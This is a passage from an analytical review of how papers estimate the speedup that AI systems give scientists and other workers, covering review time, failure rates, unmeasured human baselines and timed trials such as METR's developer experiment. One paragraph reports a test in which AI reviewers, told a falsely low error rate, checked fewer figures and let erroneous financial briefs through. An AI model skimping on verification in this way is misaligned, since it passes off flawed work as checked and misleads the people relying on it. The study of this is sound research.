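The calculation assumes that every task would take an expert the same amount of time, but some tasks were harder than others. The eight failures included none of the 18 textbook problems, three of the 30 standard ones and five of the 24 at the research frontier. If an expert needs one day for a textbook problem, three for a standard one and ten for a frontier one, the failed tasks make up 17% of the expert's time instead of 11%, and the speedup falls from 8.8 to 5.8.

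It also assumes that somebody notices every failure. One of the 72 answers was wrong and got past the Judge, and a user might have relied on it. Lijo suggests weighing such errors against the time saved by using a *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If the experts' three days are 24 working hours and they never make mistakes themselves, one missed error in 72 tasks gives a break-even defect cost of roughly 1,600 hours. The system saves time overall unless a wrong answer takes longer than that to put right, which it almost certainly wouldn't in an exploratory study but could in the design of a bridge or an engine. The error rate is also very uncertain, because it is estimated from a single error in 72 tasks.

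The example from the start of this section can now include all the terms, with ten hours of computing, three hours of checking and a failure rate of 8 in 72. The setup ratio is still 200. If a failure means repeating both the setup and the run, the whole-task ratio is 2.7, or 5.2 counting only the expert's hours.

### Checking sets a ceiling too

Checking limits the speedup even when nothing fails. Lijo shows that if a task takes H minutes unaided, and the worker spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting for the AI system and V minutes checking the output, the speedup is at most H / (P + L + V). This is another case of Amdahl's law, because the tool doesn't speed up the part that needs the worker's attention.

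OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows how much review time and failed drafts can reduce a speedup ratio. According to Lijo, an expert takes 404 minutes on an average task, GPT-5 drafts an answer in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing the draft takes 109 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. GDPval's calculation counts those drafts as acceptable and the other 61% as failures.

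| What the time with AI includes | Minutes | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 4.5 | 90 |
| Draft and review | 113.5 | 3.56 |
| Draft and review, repeated until a draft is acceptable | 291 | 1.39 |
| One draft and review, then redoing the 61% that fail | 360 | 1.12 |

The first row corresponds to the roughly 100-fold speedup that OpenAI announced. Including review time alone lowers the ratio to 3.56, and instant drafts would raise it only to 3.7. A better model would reduce the amount of work that has to be redone. If 90% of drafts were acceptable, the one-draft ratio would be 2.6.

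The 1.12 figure is pessimistic in one respect, because a draft can be usable without being better than the expert's, and fixing a weak one usually takes less time than starting again. Lijo therefore gives a range from 1.12 to 3.56. The upper end assumes that every draft is acceptable or trivial to fix. The calculation also assumes that review catches every error and takes the 109 minutes that graders took, though a reviewer at work may take more or less time.

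Better AI models may not shorten review by much. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker weighs the time spent looking for an error against the time lost by missing one. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with when missed, checking is worthwhile as long as at least about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 30% to 3% saves only about 12 minutes of checking per draft.

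People can also save time by checking less than they should, and this counts as a speedup when their work is timed. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that could look up the nine figures in each AI-drafted financial brief. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. Reviewers told the true rate let no errors through. Reviewers told it was 3% looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of their finished briefs contained an error. Based on the times stated in their instructions, they saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of trouble later. The test used a single AI model as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

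Checking also makes the human baseline important again. An error in the expert's time mostly cancels against the time spent redoing the work, because both are measured in the expert's hours, but it doesn't cancel against a fixed 109 minutes of review. Lijo's calculation assumes the experts needed 404 minutes. If they needed less than 291 minutes, the workflow with one draft, a review and redoing would be slower than working without AI, so the break-even error for the claim that GPT-5 saved any time in that workflow is only a factor of 1.39.

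## How other system papers estimate the human time

Like Yang, papers on AI systems for epidemiology, cell biology, climate science, psychology and education rely on expert times that nobody measured. None of the six papers compared in this section timed a person doing the work without AI. They are not a random sample, so they are better evidence of the forms these estimates take than of how common they are. Some papers count the small tasks in a project and multiply by a time per task. Others use estimates from the scientists who used the system, or an author's judgment of how long the whole project would have taken.

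### Multiplying a count by a time per task

A systematic review is a survey of published studies that follows fixed rules for finding, selecting and summarising them. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tests AgentSLR, a system that automates most stages of such a review for diseases like Ebola and Zika. To estimate the human time, the researchers consulted one research associate at Imperial College London's Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group who regularly works on these reviews. They multiplied the associate's time per article by the average number of articles in four of the group's reviews. AgentSLR's times come from its logs.

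| Stage | Articles | Human time per article | Human hours | AgentSLR hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding articles | 9,132 | None counted | 0 | 1.6 |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 9,132 | 45 seconds (range 30–60) | 114.2 | 1.6 |
| Converting files to text | 9,132 | None counted | 0 | 2.8 |
| Screening full texts | 1,102 | 4 minutes (range 2–6) | 73.5 | 0.6 |
| Extracting data | 395 | 30 minutes | 197.5 | 13.4 |
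| Total | | | 385.1 | 20.0 |

The ratio is 19.3. It would be 15.5 with the low end of both ranges and 23 with the high end. The uncertainty is larger than that, because data extraction makes up half the human total and has no range.

The AgentSLR paper's discussion highlights two speedups, 19.3-fold and 58-fold, neither of which appears in the abstract. The 58-fold figure compares 48.1 eight-hour workdays with 0.83 calendar days, and the paper calls it a reduction in calendar days. That would be right only for a reviewer who works seven days a week. A reviewer working 40-hour weeks would need about 9.6 weeks to do the 385 hours of work. That is 1,617 hours of elapsed time, or 81 times AgentSLR's 20 hours. The 81-fold figure is fair for someone waiting on a single reviewer, but four reviewers sharing the work would cut it to about 20-fold. The 19.3-fold figure is the better measure of work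 saved.

AgentSLR's 20 hours also depend on its choice to convert 14 files at a time. Converting them one by one would have taken about 42 hours instead of 2.8, making the total 59 hours and the ratio 6.5.

The 20 hours also don't include any checking, which the output needs. Six epidemiologists reviewed samples of the extracted data and judged about two thirds of the disease parameters relevant, but only 40% of the disease transmission models. If a reviewer spent ten minutes checking each of the 395 articles, that would add 66 hours and lower the ratio to 4.5. The paper accepts this point in general terms, since it calls its figures "conditional efficiency" and doesn't treat them as evidence that AI can replace experts.

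Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, use the same method for a system that analyses a dataset and reads the related literature for up to 12 hours. An average run covers 1,500 papers and 166 data analyses. They assume that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, and that a month has 174 working hours. That makes 375 hours of reading and 332 of analysis, or about 4.1 months.

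The number of papers and analyses counted is a bigger problem than the time assumed for each. A scientist with the same question would read perhaps fifty papers in full, not 1,500, and would skip most of the 166 analyses. The 4.1 months are therefore the time a person would need to repeat the system's work, which could be much longer than the time needed to reach the same findings. AgentSLR largely avoids this problem because the rules of a systematic review require somebody to screen every article.

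Vyncke, Nadisic and colleagues (2026) use the simplest version of the method in *Patch-based Querying Identifies Structures of Interest in Electron Microscopy*. Their tool searches a stack of microscope images, called slices, for cell structures that resemble a few examples. They assume that a person takes 20 seconds to search a slice by hand and 5 seconds to check the tool's suggestions for it, and they give no source for either number. They timed only the tool's search, which took between 2 and 38 seconds for a whole stack.

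The resulting speedups, from 3.91 to 3.97, are 20 divided by 5, reduced slightly by the search time. If checking took 10 seconds per slice, the ratio would be about 2. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to find the examples. In one of the timed setups, they come from every tenth slice, and if a user had to search those slices by hand at 20 seconds each, the ratio would drop to about 3. The tool also misses some structures. In one test, keeping the best-matching 30% of the image patches preserved 93.8% of the mitochondria.

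### Asking the scientists who used the system

Mitchener and colleagues also asked the academic groups that had worked with Kosmos how long a run's findings would have taken them. The seven estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. Asking this is better than counting papers because it starts from the result. Three of the seven discoveries reproduce results that people had already reached, so those groups may have based their estimates on their memory of a real project.

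But the collaborators supplied the data, and many are co-authors. The methods section describes how experts judged the accuracy of Kosmos's statements but doesn't give the wording of the question about time. A group could have meant six months of full-time work, or six calendar months that included teaching and other projects. If they meant full-time work, 6.14 months is 1,068 hours, or 89 times the length of a 12-hour run.

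The two estimates, 4.1 months from counting and 6.14 months from the groups, are reasonably close, but the agreement may be partly luck, even though the paper presents them as independent. The groups' estimates only about doubled between the fifth and twentieth cycles of a run, while the counting estimate would roughly quadruple if each cycle does a similar amount of work. After five cycles, then, counting would give about one month and the groups about three.

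Including the time needed to check Kosmos's claims would reduce its ratio considerably. When scientists tested 102 statements from three reports, they found 79.4% of all the statements accurate, but only 57.9% of the ones that interpreted results. An average report has three or four findings with about 25 claims each. If each claim took an hour to check, a scientist would need 75 to 100 hours per report, and the ratio of human hours without Kosmos to human hours with it would be between 11 and 14.

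*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar et al., 2026), a study by Google DeepMind, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and other institutions, does count people's time with AI. In the study, 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to write a report on the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. The software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes across all 13, including time spent correcting the AI's drafts. It couldn't record work done outside the tool, and it may have counted some idle time.

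Afterwards the scientists, who all co-wrote the paper, estimated how long a comparable task would take without AI. The abstract reports 100 to 200 person-hours, which makes the speedup 2.1 to 4.3. In a separate survey question, they estimated the speedup directly, and their answers varied much more. Seven of the 13 chose two- to threefold and four chose more than tenfold, a disagreement of a factor of three or more among people who had worked on the same report with the same tool. A tenfold speedup would imply at least 465 hours without AI, more than twice the top of the range in the abstract. Perhaps those four were thinking of their own share of the work, which averaged about three and a half hours.

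Buck and colleagues compare the scientists' estimate of 100 to 200 hours with a published median of 1,139 hours for a meta-analysis, a review that combines the statistics of many studies. They say that the two figures aren't directly comparable but agree in order of magnitude. However, 1,139 is 6 to 11 times as large, a difference of roughly one order of magnitude. The median may well be higher because a meta-analysis is a bigger job, but in that case it's little help in checking the scientists' estimate. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-only group. They also don't show that reports produced with and without the AI system would be equally good. Eight of the scientists thought their report was a solid basis that needed minor polish, and two thought theirs needed more work.

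### Judging a whole project at once

An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, describes a project in which one researcher directed several AI models to write and grade mathematics questions in the style of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The project took about 80 hours over ten days. An's estimate is that a doctoral student would have needed about six months of full-time work. The paper states that this estimate is retrospective and not based on measurement.

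An does break the estimate down, into two weeks for finding data, four for extracting and cleaning it, four for preparing textbooks, eight for writing questions, four for evaluation, and four for statistics and writing up. That makes 26 weeks, or 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week. The ratio is 13 in working time and about 18 in calendar time. The paper gives neither ratio and describes a "striking compression of elapsed time".

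From the breakdown, it seems that the student wouldn't be doing the same project. Two AI models graded about 3,100 questions each on 24 criteria, which comes to roughly 150,000 scores. If the student did this by hand in the four weeks set aside for evaluation, she would have less than four seconds per score. She would either use AI for the grading too or run a much smaller study. The six months also include writing up, which isn't among the five categories into which An divides the 80 hours.

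The AI-written questions were statistically equivalent to official SAT questions on only 9 to 12 of the 24 quality criteria, depending on the AI grader and the method of analysis. The gaps were mainly in how deeply a question tested a skill and how well its difficulty matched the target. The comparison is demanding, since a doctoral student's questions might not have matched the official ones either.

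The 80 hours are approximate, so both sides of this comparison are estimates. Human time may be an estimate even when a project keeps some records, because a log of the AI system's activity doesn't show how long the person using it worked. In *KAYROS*, Rascoussier (2026) reports more than 100 hours of active work over about two weeks to build route-planning software with AI, and describes the figure as an order of magnitude, not an audited measurement.

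Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, give an even looser estimate of the human time. Their AI agents planned three psychology studies, analysed the data and wrote the papers in about 17 hours of running time per study, excluding data collection. The researchers write that human-led work can take "weeks to months" of expert time, but don't say where that estimate comes from. If it means between two weeks and three months of full-time work, the ratio of human to AI time is between about 5 and 31.

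People had also done part of the work before the timing began. The researchers gave the agents psychological tests that were already built and hosted online, and chose tasks that fitted their ethics approval. This helps to explain why the implementation stage took the agents 30 seconds. During data collection, two experimenters monitored messages from participants. Only one of the three studies collected new data, which the other two reused. A researcher who says a psychology study takes months is probably counting much of this preparation.

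Expert reviewers praised the statistics and the writing in the three papers but found misrepresented theories, unsupported claims and contradictory participant numbers. The 17 hours don't include the time it would take to fix these problems. Several of the researchers work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system and funded the study.

Some comparisons include no estimate of the human time. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system completes a research cycle in two to three days and calls this significantly faster than human researchers, but does not say in that comparison how long the humans take.

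### How much the estimates can support

The table converts the human times to working hours. Only the AgentSLR and microscopy papers state the ratio shown. The other ratios are calculated from the times in the papers, taking "weeks to months" to mean two weeks to three months.

| System or project | Who estimated the human time | Human time | Time with AI | Ratio | Quality compared with human work |
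|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSLR | One research associate, per article | 385 hours | 20 hours of running | 19 | Lower; needs supervision |
| Kosmos, by counting | The authors, per paper and analysis | 713 hours | 12 hours of running | 59 | Not matched; 79% of statements accurate |
| Kosmos, by asking | Seven collaborating groups | 1,068 hours | 12 hours of running | 89 | As above |
| Climate report | 13 participants | 100–200 hours | 47 hours of people's time | 2.1–4.3 | Not tested |
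| SAT questions | The author | 1,040 hours | 80 hours of the author's time | 13 | Equivalent on 9–12 of 24 criteria |
| Psychology studies | The authors, no method given | 80–520 hours | 17 hours of running | 5–31 | Not tested; reviewers found errors |
| Microscopy search | The authors, per slice | 20 seconds | 5 seconds of checking, plus the search | 3.9–4.0 | Misses some structures |

The ratios range from 2 to 13 where the time with AI includes people's work, and from 5 to 89 where it includes only the machine's. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if leaving out people's time inflates the ratio.

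Estimates like these are defensible because most of the papers disclose that the human time is an estimate, a timed baseline would be expensive, and a rough figure may be enough to show that AI saves some time.

A rough estimate of the human time can be enough if the claimed speedup is large. For the SAT project to have saved no time, the student would have had to finish in two weeks instead of the estimated six months. That's hard to believe, so the gain is probably real even if the estimate is several times too high, although the student might have done a smaller project. The climate report's gain is less certain, because even at the low end of the scientists' estimates, there would be no gain if they overstated the time by a factor of 2.1. For AgentSLR, the overstatement would have to be a factor of 19 if nobody checks the output, but only 4.5 if someone spends ten minutes checking each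 article.

Measuring the human time is impractical for a six-month project, but not for all of the work in these papers. Vyncke and colleagues assumed that searching their smallest image stack by hand takes 21 minutes, so they could have measured it in less than an hour, including the time to check the tool's suggestions. Six epidemiologists had each agreed to spend up to ten hours judging AgentSLR's output for its researchers. Ten hours would have been enough to time about 20 data extractions at 30 minutes each, and data extraction is the largest part of the total human time they estimated.

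Disclosure is most useful when a paper also gives the parts of its estimate, because readers can't check a figure like "weeks to months" on its own. Readers can recalculate the AgentSLR and microscopy ratios with times they find more plausible, and they can see from An's list of weeks where the comparison fails.

### A case study that gives no ratio

*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. The researchers had an AI agent reproduce a published simulation study of quantum entanglement at a future particle collider, and its results matched the four published values to within about 2%. The agent then investigated why the simulated detector distorts the measurement, a question the researchers had not answered for it.

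The project had much of what other papers use to claim a speedup, including a working result, a known human benchmark for quality and detailed computing records. But because the researchers had not set out to record how many hours people spent on it, they make no numerical claim about speed. They still argue that agents allow "faster scientific iteration".

For future tests, they propose recording the time people spend intervening, the total elapsed time, the computing cost and the number of validated tasks completed per researcher-hour. They suggest running agents on a large set of past physics analyses with the published answers hidden, to make accuracy easy to check. Such a test would also record how agents recover from failures, how and how often people step in, and what share of tasks the agents finish without asking for help.

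Counting only validated tasks is a good idea because a fast wrong answer then doesn't count. It would also have changed the Kosmos and AgentSLR figures, since someone would have had to validate the results and log the hours. But all of these measurements describe work done with an agent. A published analysis provides the right answer but not necessarily the hours it took, so a speedup ratio would still require physicists to repeat some of the analyses without an agent while someone records their time.

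## Trials that put a clock on the expert

Four research teams recorded how much time or computing people needed to do the work without AI. The tasks were setting up an underground simulation, working out a crystal structure, sorting interview transcripts and designing machine-learning experiments. The ratios run from 2.3 to 36, far below the hundreds that Yang calculated from experts' estimates. The tasks differ too much for that gap to prove the estimates wrong, but the trials show how much even a recorded baseline depends on who does the work and under what conditions.

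### Setting up an underground simulation

GEOS is an open-source program that simulates what happens underground, for example when engineers store carbon dioxide in deep rock. To use it, a scientist writes an *input deck*, a set of text files that specify the materials, equations, schedule and outputs. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe SIGA, an add-on that helps a general coding agent write these decks. The version they compared with people gives the agent a short list of GEOS vocabulary and a tool that checks whether a file follows the program's format. Of the four trials, this one is the closest to the setup work in Yang's paper.

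Two volunteers, both geoscientists with graduate-level training who had never used GEOS, had to set up a simulation of carbon dioxide pushing salt water along a line. The task is one of the easier problems in the benchmark and needs two files, of 172 and 61 lines. They got the same written introduction as the agent and the same GEOS files, with the answers removed. Ho and colleagues scored each deck from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference deck.

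| Who wrote the deck | Minutes | Score for the first file | Score for the whole deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First geoscientist, one-hour session | 48 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Second geoscientist, one-hour session | 47 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| First geoscientist, no time limit | about 180 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Coding agent without SIGA | about 7 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Coding agent with SIGA | about 5 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.90 |

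Neither geoscientist got to the second file within the hour, about ten minutes of which went on explanation and preparation. Those sessions therefore give only a lower limit on the speedup. If 48 minutes is too short to finish both files, the ratio is more than 9. The first geoscientist later worked without a time limit and finished both files in about three hours, which gives the ratio of 36.

That ratio rests on one person's second attempt at a task they had already worked on for 48 minutes. It isn't clear whether the 180 minutes include the first session. Ho and colleagues list that time beside a count of web pages visited that covers both sessions, so the time probably does too. If it doesn't, the full time was 228 minutes and the ratio is about 46.

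The participants timed themselves from opening the task description to finishing the deck, and reported the result. Self-timing is less reliable than a log but much more reliable than remembering how long a project took last year. Ho and colleagues also collected the participants' browser histories, which provide a rough check on the reported times. The histories show no visits to AI chatbots, which participants were discouraged but not blocked from using.

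Much of the three hours went on learning the software. The first geoscientist wrote that the sections for outputs and scheduling took two thirds of the time, and the second complained that those sections "took forever" to understand. A GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user who started from a working deck would need less than 30 minutes, which would make the ratio less than 6. The abstract gives the three hours as the time of "a domain expert" and doesn't mention that GEOS was new to that expert.

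The 30 minutes are also an estimate, since nobody timed an experienced user. Both figures are plausible, but for different users. The 36-fold speedup applies to a geologist who needs one GEOS simulation and would otherwise have to learn the program. A group that runs GEOS every week would get a 6-fold speedup at most.

The same developer estimated "a couple of days" for decks that combine several kinds of physics. On the ten hardest test problems, the agent with SIGA averaged 5.7 minutes. Counting a couple of days as two eight-hour days gives a ratio of about 170, much closer to Yang's. But the agent's average score on those problems was only 0.77, and on one of them every version of the agent scored close to zero. The largest ratio therefore again depends on an untimed estimate, and it is for work that the agent often doesn't finish properly.

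A deck with a high score can still be wrong, because the score measures similarity without running the simulation. In GEOS, a misspelled name can silently remove the inflow of carbon dioxide from a simulation that otherwise runs normally. A careful user would therefore check the agent's deck. If the check took 15 minutes, and the human times already included such checks, the ratio would fall from 36 to 9 for the newcomer and from 6 to 1.5 for the experienced user.

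### From neutron data to a publishable crystal structure

In *NeuDiff Agent*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a crystal structure analysis from start to finish. At the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, scientists fire neutrons at a crystal and work out the positions of its atoms from how the neutrons scatter. The AI agent guides a user through this analysis and runs the software. The clock started at the user's first query and stopped when checkCIF, an automated check that crystallographers use before publication, gave the structure no alerts at the two most serious levels.

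That endpoint makes the result easier to interpret than a setup ratio, because the total includes computing, waiting and repairs. In the test case, the first check raised six alerts at the most serious level, and seven corrections followed before the file was ready. Xiao and colleagues report 435 minutes for the manual analysis. With the agent, the average was 86.5 minutes using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and 94.4 minutes using GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The manual analysis therefore took 5.0 and 4.6 times as long, respectively.

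They also used the logs to divide the time between user and machine. Machine time is the time the language model takes to respond plus the time the scientific software runs. User time is the rest, including any coffee break the user takes while the agent waits for approval. The division matters to a laboratory that wants to know how many hours its scientists would save, because the fivefold ratio doesn't measure that.

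The 435 minutes come from a single manual run by one experienced user, so its variability is unknown. Xiao and colleagues ran the agent five times with each model, and its times varied little, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 3.5 minutes.

A rough calculation shows how much the single manual run could matter. Suppose that experienced users' times follow a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of k. A baseline averaged over n people then has a 95% margin of a factor of

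k^(1.96/√n)

If k is 2, the margin is a factor of 3.9 with one person, 2.0 with four and 1.4 with sixteen. The ratio of 5.0 could therefore be from 1.3 to 20 with one person. A smaller spread seems more likely for a routine analysis like this one, and if k is 1.3, that range narrows to 3.0 to 8.4. The agent probably saves time either way, but the small error margins make "fivefold" look more precise than it is.

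The agent also had a head start, because somebody had already worked out what to do. Xiao and colleagues recorded an unaided analysis, including the user's decisions, and turned it into a fixed list of prompts for all the agent runs. This made the runs comparable, but a new crystal would need new decisions, with or without the agent. If the manual user spent two of the seven and a quarter hours making the original decisions, the remaining 315 minutes would give a ratio of 3.6.

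### Sorting interview transcripts

Aid organisations have to sort many interviews by topic, which researchers call coding. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 configurations of AI models on 150 short transcripts, which an AI model had written in the voices of refugees describing what they lacked. Two experienced coders chose the main need in each transcript from nine categories. They took an average of 7.5 hours each, or three minutes per transcript, including time to read the instructions. Marston and colleagues don't explain how they recorded these hours.

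Here Marston and colleagues assumed the time with AI, not the expert's time. They estimate that a user of KoboToolbox, the data-collection platform whose makers led the study, needs 5 to 10 seconds to request the coding of one transcript. Using 10 seconds, they get 25 minutes for 150 transcripts. That is a saving of 94%, or an 18-fold speedup. Using 5 seconds would make the speedup 36-fold.

They leave out checking, on the grounds that somebody should verify the codes whether a person or a model assigned them. The reasoning is fair, but an equal amount of checking doesn't cancel out of a ratio. If verification takes one minute per transcript, it adds 150 minutes to both sides:

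(450 + 150) / (25 + 150) = 3.4

The time saved is 425 minutes in both calculations, but the ratio falls from 18 to 3.4 because the checking takes six times as long as the clicking.

Checking the AI's codes might also take longer than checking a person's. The best model agreed with the final human answers 92.6% of the time. Marston and colleagues recommend that people systematically review transcripts that a model assigns to categories where models often erred, such as physical safety and discrimination.

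The human coders also did more work than the models, so the recorded 7.5 hours may be the wrong baseline even if it is accurate. After choosing the main need, the coders rated how relevant every other category was to the transcript, while the models named only the main need. If those ratings took half of the coders' time, the ratio would be 9 without checking and 2.1 with it.

### Measuring the advantage in computing time

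Machine-learning researchers often have to wait for GPUs, the expensive processors widely used to train AI models, so using them well can matter more than working fast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently people and AI models choose experiments. The benchmark has eight research tasks on topics such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code, so coding speed doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU.

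The result is a *compute multiplier*, the GPU time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker attempt's final score. They count all 40 hours for the weaker attempt, but only the hours the stronger one took to first reach that score. If the expert reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

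In results from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, so this figure will probably soon be outdated.

This trial has by far the strongest human baseline of the four. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models' figures are averages over six attempts per task, so the trial compares an average model attempt with the best of about three human attempts. The multiplier would be higher if the baseline were a typical expert's attempt.

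The same trial gives quite different ratios for other resources. The median expert worked 67 hours and the median model run took 48 hours, a ratio of 1.4. This ratio is rough because it pools strong and weak models and compares the experts' working hours with the models' elapsed time. Faster reasoning could hardly raise it much, since about 40 of the model's hours are GPU time, which faster reasoning would not shorten. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, which is 32 times the $282 cost of an attempt by Opus 5.5.

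The confidence interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between them by orders of magnitude. It also treats the experts' results as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a different 24 people would have done better or worse.

Each task has a quick, reliable score that shows whether an idea worked, which suits the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison had used the score. But much real research has no such score, so 2.3 may be too high there.

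### What timing leaves unsettled

Timing the work as it happens removes several problems with the estimates in earlier sections. Nobody has to remember how long a project took or decide whether a "day" means eight hours or 24. A trial can also define where the work ends, as Xiao and colleagues did with their automated check. But a recorded time depends on who did the work and under what conditions, so readers need to know both.

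Published guidance on human baselines covers many of these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, asks authors to describe the resources that participants could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. It also asks them to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than an average. The standard wasn't written for speedup ratios, but these points apply well to the four trials.

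| Trial | People behind the baseline | Relevant experience | A difference between the human and AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 1 for the 36-fold ratio | Geoscience, but not GEOS | The person had already tried the task |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1 | Experienced user | The agent followed prompts made from an earlier human analysis |
| Marston and colleagues | 2 | Experienced coders | People rated every category, models named one |
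| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24, using the best attempt per task | Research related to the task | Best human attempt against average model attempt |

Some of these differences bias the ratios towards the AI system and others towards the human. None of the trials randomly assigned tasks to people working with and without AI. Random assignment would have helped separate the effect of the AI from differences in the people and the instructions.

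Studies also need to report time limits, but the *HumanVQA* audit found that benchmark reports almost never do. In the GEOS trial, the first geoscientist's deck scored 0.54 after an hour and 0.93 after about three. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that the geoscientist couldn't do the job, when they actually needed more time.

Unfamiliar equipment can distort a baseline even when the participants know their subject. In the TasteVal trial, an automatic monitor rejected experiment proposals that were too vague to carry out. The best expert attempts averaged 5.6 rejections, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the experts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, which suggests they were learning how to write for the system. Rejected proposals use no GPU time, so they don't directly affect the compute multiplier, but they do add to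 the experts' working hours. A ratio based on those hours would partly measure how long people take to get used to the test.

The choice of tasks is the hardest limit to remove. Ho and colleagues timed people on an easy problem, Xiao and colleagues used a routine dataset, and the transcripts were all under 150 words. TasteVal's tasks are much longer, but its 24 expert attempts cost $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total. Few developers of scientific software could afford that for a baseline. Researchers are therefore least likely to time the projects that experts say would take them weeks or months, which produce many of the largest ratios.

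## Randomized experiments and the gap between felt and measured speed

Random assignment, which the four timed trials lacked, gives the groups with and without AI a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. Workers' own forecasts are still useful in such an experiment, because errors in them tend to cancel out when the two groups are compared. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, makes this point about METR's experiment with software developers, who forecast the time for each task before they knew whether they could use AI. Suppose tasks take twice as long as forecast without AI and 2.4 times as long as forecast with it. AI has then added 20% to the time, even though the forecasts were too low. A self-reported baseline has no second group for comparison, so its errors remain in the estimated speedup.

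### METR's experiment with 16 developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* is still one of the best sources on how well experts judge their own speed. It is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI tools can do, because most of the work took place in February and March 2025, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and the code editor Cursor.

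The 16 developers had an average of five years of experience with their open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. They listed 246 issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up the larger ones so that each would take about two hours or less. They then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, a coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each issue. AI was allowed on 136 issues and forbidden on 110.

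One issue was that a program for splitting text into sentences treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to be fixed without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

METR also asked 88 outside experts to predict the result and offered them money for accurate predictions. After the experiment, it asked the developers how much AI had changed how long their tasks took.

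| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.6 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.6 |
| Developers, forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, looking back | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The ratio that the developers gave looking back was too high by a factor of about 1.5.

The 19% comes from a regression that uses the forecasts to correct for difficulty:

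log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the actual time, F is the forecast without AI, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining error. The effect of AI is e^β − 1. Correcting for the forecasts matters because the AI group happened to get slightly harder issues, and without the correction, the estimated slowdown would be 34%. Doubling every forecast would change α but not β.

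Screen recordings support the active times the developers reported. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recorded time and 24% based on reported time. The developers therefore knew roughly how long they had worked, even though they misjudged how AI affected that time.

The recordings also show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for the output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve an issue with AI before starting again by hand.

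It isn't clear why the slower work felt faster, but it may have been easier. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the experiment. Their forecasts of where AI would help were also partly right, since AI didn't slow them down on the issues where they expected to save the most time, a third or more.

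### How good the forecasts without AI were

The forecasts of time without AI are self-reported baselines, and they can be compared with actual times for the 110 issues done without AI. The paper gives an average of two hours over all 246 issues and a 34% difference between the groups, which together imply the actual times in the table below.

| Average minutes per issue | AI forbidden | AI allowed |
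|---|---|---|
| Forecast without AI | 106 | 116 |
| Forecast with AI | 82 | 87 |
| Actual | about 101 | about 135 |

On average, the developers' self-reported baseline, their estimate of how long the work would take without AI, was only about 5% too high. Their forecasts for working with AI were much less accurate, since they expected to take 87 minutes and took about 135.

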